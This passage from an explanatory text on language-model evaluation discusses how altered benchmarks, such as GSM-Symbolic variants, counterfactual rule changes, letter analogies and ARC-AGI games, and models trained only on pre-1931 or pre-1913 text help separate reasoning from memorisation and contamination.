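The original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has γ = 5.1. The new version above, with 72, 45, 38 and 275, has γ = 7.5. The numbers in the new versions are larger overall, contrary to the original paper's claim that their range did not increase significantly. When the researchers added γ to their equation, the change between old and new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused those four drops, since adding a related variable also makes the estimate of b less precise.

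Długosz and colleagues ran a better test by having the eight models write their solutions as short Python programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect on any model, and Phi-2's drop disappeared, although it had persisted through two rewordings of the instructions in ordinary English. This suggests that weak arithmetic caused Phi-2's drop. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop occurred only with the original prompt format and had little to do with the size of the numbers. The researchers found no explanation for these two models' drops except that the models repeat patterns from their training data.

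Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names in the problems left most scores near the original, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Contamination would produce this pattern, because a memorised answer remains correct when only the names change. Harder arithmetic would also produce it, so the comparison can't establish whether contamination was the cause.

### New numbers or a new method

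A new version of the toy problem is solved by the same method as the old one. The LiveCodeBench problems that Zhang, Dev and colleagues rewrote also kept their solution methods. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), a set of altered competition problems, distinguishes changes that keep the method from changes that require a different one.

The toy problem can illustrate the difference. Suppose the text no longer gives the total, but says that a fifth of all the toys are bouncy balls. There are still 31 blocks, 8 animals and 9 rings, 48 toys in all. If b is the number of balls, the solver now needs an equation:

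b = (48 + b) / 5, so b = 12

The story is almost the same, but subtracting from a given total no longer gives the answer. A model that matches the story to a familiar solution will answer incorrectly.

Changing the method needed to solve a problem is more reasonably called a shift than changing its numbers. A problem with new numbers from the same range is out-of-example but still typical of GSM8K, while a change of method alters how the wording relates to the solution. However, this shift is known only relative to the original benchmark. School textbooks have plenty of problems about a fraction of an unknown total, so the altered problem may be common in the training data. It is also harder, so interpreting a lower score requires a comparison with people's scores or with scores on equally hard problems of a familiar kind.

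The templates with added clauses fall somewhere between the two. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In the next version, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the answer is $24. A further version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the answer to $18. The added clauses require more steps of a familiar kind, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Lower scores on these versions are therefore poor evidence that a model imitates instead of reasoning.

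### Training on templates

Anyone can also use templates to make training problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems generated from 50 templates with one added clause, none of which appeared in the test. The model's accuracy rose slightly on other problems with one added clause but fell on problems with two. They conclude that more training data will not improve reasoning, but one round of fine-tuning on one small model is far too little evidence for such a general claim.

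The experiment does show how practice on templates could affect a test. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates and problems, so later developers could train on them or on similar ones. A model trained this way would have practised solving the same problem with many different numbers, so the test would be in-distribution for it even if every individual problem were new. An evaluator who can't see the training data can't tell whether a good score came from such practice.

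### Five small kiwis

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drops on GSM-NoOp were statistically significant for all 25 models. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

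Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on questions that contained an irrelevant clause. Before each question, they gave the model eight other versions of the same problem without such a clause, each with its correct solution. Accuracy barely changed for most of the models they show, although some weaker models improved a lot.

Whether these errors are failures of reasoning depends on the clause. A reader may wonder why anyone would mention small kiwis if they didn't matter. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reasonable person might leave out the donated items. But some errors can't be explained by a reasonable reading of the problem. For example, one problem lists current prices, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated last year's bill instead.

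*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much ambiguity matters. It used a substitute for GSM-NoOp, which Apple had not released. Claude Opus 4.6 added irrelevant clauses to 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and only 117 problems had clauses that could not. One rejected clause mentioned that a bag of the same product had held 8 kilograms the previous season. One accepted clause offered a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, but the customer in the problem did not buy that many.

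On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models had in the original study. On the 117 clear cases they lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. The smaller losses came from the choice of questions and don't show that models have got better at ignoring irrelevant information, because the GPT-4o version tested, from August 2024, had them too. The post nevertheless presents them as evidence that the old findings no longer describe the best models.

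The filter may also have made the test too easy. GPT-5.5 kept the clauses that it could recognise as irrelevant, and other language models can probably ignore the same clauses easily. A person might see at once that the size of a kiwi doesn't matter in a problem that GPT-5.5 rejects as ambiguous.

A score of 95% on only 117 problems has a margin of error of about 4 points by the usual formula, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that this formula tends to understate the uncertainty in small test sets. A second filter, with Opus 4.6 as the judge, kept 36% of the problems, and there was again no significant drop. But the two judges often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant, and the post doesn't report that people checked the clauses.

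## Tasks with invented rules

GSM-Symbolic's templates change the numbers in a problem but leave the rules of arithmetic alone. An evaluator can also keep a familiar kind of problem and change one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks this way. They describe a task as a function

y = f(x, w)

where x is the input, w is the set of rules in force and y is the right answer. For the input "35 + 48", y is 83 under the usual rules and 84 if the numbers are in base 9. Changing w without notice would be a concept shift, but Wu and colleagues state the changed rule in the prompt, so a model that misses it has no excuse.

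They claim only that base 9 is less common than base 10 in the training data, not that it is absent. Outsiders can be confident that it is less common without seeing the corpus.

### One sum in two bases

In base 10, a column carries when it reaches ten, and in base 9, when it reaches nine. In 35 + 48, the right-hand column is 5 + 8, or thirteen.

- In base 10, thirteen is one ten and three. Write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 83.
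- In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four. Write 4 and carry 1. The left-hand column is again 8, and the answer is 84.

Converting to base 10 confirms the second answer. In base 9, 35 means 3 × 9 + 5 = 32, and 48 means 4 × 9 + 8 = 44. Their sum is 76, or 8 × 9 + 4, which is written as 84 in base 9.

Wu and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several number bases. When they told it to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

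A model might fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. The researchers therefore added comprehension checks, which are easier questions with different answers under the old and new rules. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. After 38 comes 39 in base 10 but 40 in base 9. GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks, in per cent, were:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
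|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | All directions reversed | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Recalling a note of a famous tune | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
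| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

In the chess task, half the openings were legal, so a score of 53.6% is barely better than guessing. The compass result looks worse than it is because an item counted as right only if GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly. GPT-4 placed 36% of the individual objects correctly.

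The checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 had overlooked the new rules. They don't prove that it could apply the rules reliably, since a sum may need the carrying rule twice. But if GPT-4 applied that rule correctly 90% of the time, it would succeed twice in a row 81% of the time, far above 38.6%.

### Harder or less familiar

A changed rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have more digits on average, and that musicians often recall a tune in its usual key before moving it to another, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect people could handle the new rules given enough time and might do worse under time pressure.

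The paper's own data help separate familiarity from difficulty, because difficulty alone can't explain two gaps in GPT-4's scores. Base 8 is no harder than base 9 for someone who understands carrying, but it is much more common because programmers use it. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 got 82.3% of the base-8 sums right and only 23.4% of the base-9 sums. With the instruction, the gap was smaller, at 60.2% against 38.6%. In the compass task, GPT-4 scored 71% when north and south changed places but 23% when east and west did. The two swaps are equally simple, but the first may be more familiar because some graphics software puts the vertical axis upside down.

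GPT-4 could mostly add in base 9, despite its low score with the plain prompt. When the researchers put 16 solved sums before each question, its base-9 accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. They emphasise the gap that remained, since it scored 99.9% in base 10 with the same help, but the examples had closed most of the original gap. Solved examples in the matching style also removed part of GPT-3.5's trouble with Shakespearean film reviews.

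Wu and colleagues also found that models that scored higher under the usual rules tended to score higher under the changed ones. They conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model. All four models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### The alphabet in a new order

Three groups of researchers disputed whether a changed rule tests the intended skill. The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students on letter puzzles. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. GPT-3 outperformed the average student on most puzzle types, and the researchers credited it with a general ability to reason by analogy.

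Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that GPT-3's training data included such puzzles. They made up an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and gave it to GPT-3 in the prompt. With this alphabet, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t becomes b f z n. They also widened the step from one letter to two.

With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the original ones. GPT-3 held up on the other two types, which involve deleting a repeated letter or sorting the letters. Hodel and West point out that these require no new letter from the alphabet. Their check that GPT-3 could process the shuffled alphabet was lenient. It required GPT-3 to keep only 30% of its original accuracy under a milder change, and GPT-3 fell short of that on one type of puzzle.

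### Counting or analogy

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet also tests the ability to work out positions in an unfamiliar list. They argue that a solver needs this skill to find the letter two places after k, and that language models are known to be bad at counting.

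They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, and it often used a program to look up each letter's position. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. These scores were not significantly different from those of about 200 people. GPT-4 without programs did significantly worse. To rule out memorisation of Hodel and West's published puzzles, they repeated the test with another shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same result.

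Besides the ability to count, the two versions differed in how they answered. Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with programs usually wrote out its reasoning first, which may itself have helped. Better evidence for their explanation comes from the ten puzzles that extend a sequence by a two-letter step. GPT-4 got nine wrong, and in those nine it had not used a program to measure the step.

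Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver, they argue, only needs to know which letter comes next, not its position in the alphabet. When they tested this, GPT-4 named the next letter in their shuffled alphabets every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Yet its accuracy on the simplest puzzles, averaged over ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets, was 45.2%, compared with 75.4% for people. People's accuracy barely changed between alphabets, while GPT-4's fell.

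This is a strong reply for one-letter steps, though answering a direct question about the next letter is easier than noticing, unprompted, that a string's last letter has moved one place along. The counting explanation is more plausible for Hodel and West's puzzles with two-letter steps, which the people tested by Webb and colleagues also found significantly harder.

Lewis and Mitchell have further evidence from a puzzle that involves no alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented a test in which the solver completes a grid of digits, and they argued that its novelty ruled out mimicry of the training data. The blank was always in the bottom right-hand corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, and in a separate test replaced the digits with symbols:

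| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Using symbols made the grids look stranger but barely lowered the models' scores, while moving the blank lowered them by over 30 points. Counting can't explain this drop. Nor can trouble finding the blank, at least for GPT-4, which located it correctly in all nine positions of a simple grid. One possible explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, so a blank in the last position turns the puzzle into ordinary text continuation. If so, the drop comes from an unfamiliar format rather than unfamiliar content.

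Nobody in this exchange disputes that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, but there is disagreement about which skill they failed at, and a single accuracy score can't show which it was. An evaluator who changes a rule therefore needs to test separately any other skills the new rule requires.

The changed puzzles were not much harder for people, but this is limited evidence about models. Hodel and West note that adults would beat children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children can't reason. The comparison is also uninformative when people struggle too. On puzzles with one further complication, such as a reversed or longer string, people averaged 35.8% and GPT-4 averaged 27.1%.

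### Puzzles designed to be new

The counterfactual tasks alter familiar problems, whereas every puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is supposed to have its own rule. François Chollet introduced the corpus in 2019, when he was a researcher at Google. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting.

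To keep the test items out of training data, the designers split them into sets with different levels of secrecy. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a competition based on the puzzles, lists 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private puzzles and 100 private ones. The semi-private puzzles, which are for testing commercial models, are unpublished but could leak because each test sends them to the developer's servers. The private puzzles are for programs that the organisers can run themselves.

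Two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. In a larger study, ten crowd workers attempted each public evaluation puzzle, and 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. That 99% is the group's combined score, and a typical worker would score lower.

The same caution applies to the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the designers had removed the puzzles that fewer than two people solved. A puzzle therefore counts as solvable even if only two out of ten people solve it, a success rate of 20%.

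Early scores on the new set were very low. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 53.0% on the first set and 3.0% on the second, where the designers regard anything below 5% as noise. Part of the drop must be due to greater difficulty, since people take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle in the first set and about 300 seconds in the second.

### Games without instructions

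The third version replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells that the player changes by pressing a few keys or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games again refers to this condition and is not an average score. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that number is h and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

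(h / a)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

The best semi-private score at the March release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would also score about 62.7%, so the score is not the share of games solved.

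The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games and determines what the model can remember. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the model was the same in both cases. The 62.7% is the better figure to compare with the March scores, because the March set-up was similarly minimal.

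### Secret items and new kinds of item

Even if the test puzzles are secret, a model may have trained on puzzles of the same kind. Once the format is public, a developer can produce practice puzzles in that format without seeing the secret ones, much as later developers could train on problems made from GSM-Symbolic's templates. The foundation describes a cycle in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. The cycle can continue for millions of puzzles.

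A developer could cover a secret test set thoroughly by generating random games for training. Suppose each game combines three mechanics, such as gravity, locked doors or moving guards, out of 40 that designers commonly use. There are 9,880 possible combinations, so a million random games would cover each one about 100 times. A secret game with three of those mechanics would be out-of-example, but the model would already have trained on about 100 games with the same combination.

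The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, such as 3 to green, in a passage of its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data. It doesn't show that Google trained on generated puzzles, because the model could have learned the code from the public puzzles and discussions of them.

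The evidence that practice material can help is clearer. The winning entry in the 2025 competition used generated puzzles and further training at test time to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Together, the two methods took a small model well past o3's 3.0%, although their separate contributions are unknown and the scores come from different secret test sets.

With *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tried to make the secret games new in kind as well. The private games use mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones. The designers also had a practical test of whether two games were too similar. If L(A) and L(B) are the lengths of programs that solve games A and B, and L(A, B) is the length of one program that solves both, the games are probably too similar if

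L(A, B) ≤ ½ · (L(A) + L(B))

For example, if two solutions take 200 lines each, a joint solution of 200 lines or fewer suggests that the games share most of their logic.

These measures establish that the private games differ from the public ones, but not that they differ from the training data. A developer can train a model on any games, including ones with mechanics that the public set lacks. The private games are also harder by design, so a lower score on them would not isolate the effect of novelty.

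In an experiment with Opus 4.6, researchers built a harness around three public games and then tested it on public games they had not seen. It raised the score on one from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another stayed at 0%. Because preparation can help with one game and fail on another, the foundation excludes systems prepared specially for the benchmark from its official leaderboard, including models trained on lookalike games. The exclusion applies only "to the extent possible", and the foundation has no access to commercial models' training data.

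In its account of Astra, ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, but it describes behaviour that suggests real learning during play. Astra used its own compact notation to write down the rules it discovered, and used those rules to plan. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, which ARC Prize calls meaningful progress towards generalisation.

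Practice could also explain part of that efficiency. The baseline comes from people who are seeing each game for the first time and use many of their actions to find out what the controls do. Someone who had played thousands of similar games would waste fewer moves, even in a new one. Astra can also reason at length before each move, because only moves count as actions. A test could give people several weeks of practice on similar games and then have them play the secret ones. This would show how much of Astra's lead over first-time players practice could explain.

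## Models whose training text can be inspected

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. But for some smaller models, researchers chose the training data themselves or can search all of it. This lets them check two common assumptions. One is that a model trained only on text from before a certain date has no knowledge from after that date. The other is that test items missing from the training data must come from a different distribution.

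### Trained on text from before 1931

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The corpus includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose this cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

They also trained a twin model on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web text. According to the model page, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training. A difference between the two models' scores should therefore come from the training data.

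On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin on average, but the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. The gap on knowledge questions shrank by about half when Levine and colleagues removed questions that someone in 1930 could not have understood or answered. They suspect the rest comes from the mix of subjects and from poor transcription, since software had to read the old text from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Because the twins' training texts differ in quality as well as age, the remaining gap can't be attributed to age alone.

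*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reversed the comparison by testing both models on questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930, which were unfamiliar material for the modern twin. When the task was to restore a missing phrase or sentence, talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On questions about knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%.

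However, talkie may have trained on some of the books behind these questions. Underwood and colleagues started with a random sample from Institutional Books, a collection released by the Institutional Data Initiative, and talkie's developers acknowledge building on that organisation's work. *Chronologic* found no sign that models had memorised the books, but it checked only four modern models. Talkie's developers could search their corpus for the 187 source texts and retrain without them.

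### Surprise at dated events

Later events should be harder for a model trained on old text to predict. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested this on several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from Harvard Library's books.

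They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. For each one, they gave the model a description followed by the year, and measured its surprise in bits per byte:

surprise = −Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

The sum covers the description and the year, and dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable, as the per-character average does in the GSM1k study. If a description is 100 bytes long and the negative log probabilities add up to 90, the surprise is 90 / (0.693 · 100), or about 1.30 bits per byte.

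The averages before and after each model's cutoff were:

| Model (base version) | Training text ends | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |

Each historical model's curve starts to rise around its own cutoff and stays higher afterwards. The curve for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, is fairly flat and declines slightly for recent decades, so descriptions of twentieth-century events are not harder for every model to predict.

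Part of the rise in surprisal may come from the year itself, since a corpus that ends in 1913 mentions 1864 far more often than 1964. A model could therefore assign a lower probability to the description of a later event even if the description contained nothing else new.

Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie's surprisal rose after 1930, most steeply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The gradual rise suggests that surprisal depends partly on how far the world has changed, because missing facts alone should have caused a jump in 1931. A report from 1965 may be about astronauts, whereas one from 1935 is mostly about countries and technologies that existed in 1930.

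### What the surprise curve measures

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) changed the training text to test what affects such a curve. The main model has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 Classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The test passages came from year-by-year histories compiled after that date. Liu divided the model's prediction error by that of a modern model to adjust for passage difficulty. This ratio was 38% higher for passages about events after 1840 than for those about events up to 1820.

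Relative surprise had been increasing since the 1770s, not just since 1840, and was already well above its earlier level in the 1820s. The court chronicles that dominate the corpus for this dynasty end in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's records until 1856.

Liu then trained smaller models on two versions of the corpus, one with 2.7% more text, mostly court records and books from after 1820. The added text reduced the increase in relative surprise from 33% to 16%. The two models' surprise stayed within about 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

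A surprise curve therefore shows which years the training sources cover well, not necessarily when the corpus ends. Effective cutoffs estimated from Wikipedia versions have the same limitation. A curve can also miss small amounts of later text. Liu searched the corpus for signs of modern editing and found that one medical classic contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the trained model had revealed them.

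### Python for a model from 1930

No text from before 1931 contains Python code, so a Python task is close to out-of-distribution in the strongest sense, where the training data has no items of that kind. Levine and colleagues tested a series of historical models and matching web-trained ones on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They included other Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

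The historical models did far worse than the web-trained ones, but they improved slowly as training computation increased. Their correct answers were all single-line programs or small changes to an example. In one task, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. Talkie solved this by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

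Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. But 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model has probability p of making the right change in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

With p = 3%, this is about 95%. A better test of understanding would compare how often the model changed the sign with how often it made other single-character changes, such as replacing the 5 with another digit.

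Talkie could not have learned Python's notation from its training text, so it had to learn it from the examples in the prompt. Without them, it would have had no way to know what counts as a valid program. The test therefore measures how well old text prepares a model to pick up a new notation from a few examples.

### Old prose for old and new models

Wang, Chen and colleagues rewrote film reviews in the style of Shakespeare and the Bible, and GPT-4 scored lower on the rewritten reviews. The rewriting might have damaged the reviews, and the study had no historical model for comparison. If a model trained on old text did better on the rewritten reviews than on the originals, while a modern model did worse, damage alone could not explain the difference.

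Luo and colleagues found this pattern with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept 5,362 items that required no knowledge of modern life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then moved some of these into a setting before 1800, with older language to match, which produced 2,048 rewritten items. In their example, "baking cookies" becomes "baking biscuits at the hearth". Accuracy, in per cent, was:

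| Model | Selected items | Rewritten items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 | −12.2 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 | +3.7 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 | +3.8 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 | +1.1 |

Four of the five score changes are statistically significant; Talkie's is not. If the rewritten questions had simply been badly written or easier, every model's score would have moved in the same direction. Instead, the modern models' scores fell and two historical models' scores rose, so the effect of the rewriting must have depended on the text each model was trained on.

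Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to language style, but the rewriting also changed objects and settings, and an object such as a hearth is itself more familiar to a model trained on old books. The table's two columns cover different numbers of items, so the changes it shows are approximate. The significance tests, however, compared both versions of the same 2,048 items.

### How later knowledge gets into an old corpus

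Levine and colleagues call historical models "contamination-free by construction", but they also report leaks. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed some of his New Deal laws. A caption attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, while the text refers to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

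The researchers had used a classifier to remove documents containing phrases that came into use later. Some modern text gets past such a filter because its catalogue date is wrong, or because an old book has a new introduction or footnotes. Transcribing scanned pages can also add modern text. Modern image-reading models transcribe old pages more accurately than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.

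Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses and editors' credits from TypewriterLM's corpus. They also built the list of tokens from the historical text to keep out modern vocabulary. Even so, the model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The researchers traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library catalogue lists every volume of a series under the year the series started, so later volumes had passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included a recent volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789.

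Modern influences can also enter through post-training. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers taken from historical sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to produce responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After the rating stage, the smaller version wrote in listicles, a habit it can't have learned from the historical sources.

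### Only words from the source

To keep modern language out of post-training, Luo and colleagues restricted the vocabulary of the answers. For a source passage p from before 1913, they accepted a response only if every word in it belonged to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Numbers also had to appear in the passage. A program enforced the rule, with some allowance for different word endings and scanning errors.

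They made two training sets this way. The smaller has 1,030 examples, most with questions that Claude Opus wrote and people checked. For the larger, with 287,860 examples, they trained TypewriterLM to write the questions, and another language model removed poor ones.

The rule makes it much harder for an answer to introduce a modern term, name or date, but it doesn't necessarily restrict what the answer means. One could assemble the sentence "Women have the right to vote", which was false in most countries in 1900, from a passage of that year containing the words "women", "right" and "vote". Modern models also helped choose the examples, so their preferences could still affect which old sentences TypewriterLM learned to imitate.

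### Recall before and after the cutoff

To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked each model to explain the events from their test and say when they had happened. They left out events whose description mentioned a year, and those that the modern model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not explain and date correctly. This left 1,744. Gemini also marked the answers. Under the strict rule, a correct answer had to include the right year and some accurate information that was not in the question. Under the relaxed rule, the extra information was enough. The shares of correct answers, in per cent, were:

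| Model after instruction tuning | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| talkie | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The models score so low on events from the years their training text covers that a low score on events after the cutoff is hard to interpret. The scores do show that the training text covers later events much less well than earlier ones. If TypewriterLM's corpus had covered both equally well, the version with more examples should have passed the strict test on about 72 of the 1,168 later events, but it passed on only one.

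But the test can't rule out that a model has learned about later events. Talkie scored zero on later events under the strict rule, although its developers had already found that it had learned about the United Nations. In an earlier run by Luo and colleagues, it also correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. A model may learn a fact from a few stray documents but reproduce it only occasionally.

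The relaxed scores could be wrong in the other direction, because a model can sometimes guess a detail from the description. For example, a model asked about the founding of an international labour organisation might correctly guess that governments sent delegates.

An evaluator who uses a historical model therefore has to look for leaks that matter to the test being run. Talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt would invalidate a test of whether it can forecast the 1932 election, but would not obviously affect a test of whether it can write Python.

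### Removing similar pictures from the training data

With an open corpus, researchers can also remove the training items most similar to a test and retrain the model. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) used this method on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP does unusually well on test sets designed to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. But CLIP models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, which might include images very similar to the test pictures.

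The researchers took LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, and removed images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images were. In the simplest reading, they removed any LAION image that was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was.

Models trained on the reduced collection lost little accuracy and still did far better on the unusual test sets than ImageNet models with comparable accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures therefore can't be the main reason for CLIP's success.

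The models' training data may still have included the unusual styles. Suppose a test contains a pencil sketch of a violin, and the most similar image in ImageNet is a photograph of one. The rule would probably remove most sketches of violins from LAION, but it could leave sketches of things that aren't in the test. A model could learn from those how a drawing relates to the object it depicts, and apply this to violins.

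Removing close matches thus tests whether a model needs to have seen nearly the same picture. Researchers have to remove every drawing from the training data, whatever its subject, to test whether the model can handle a style it has never seen. Good results on the first test do not predict good results on the second.

### From open models to closed ones

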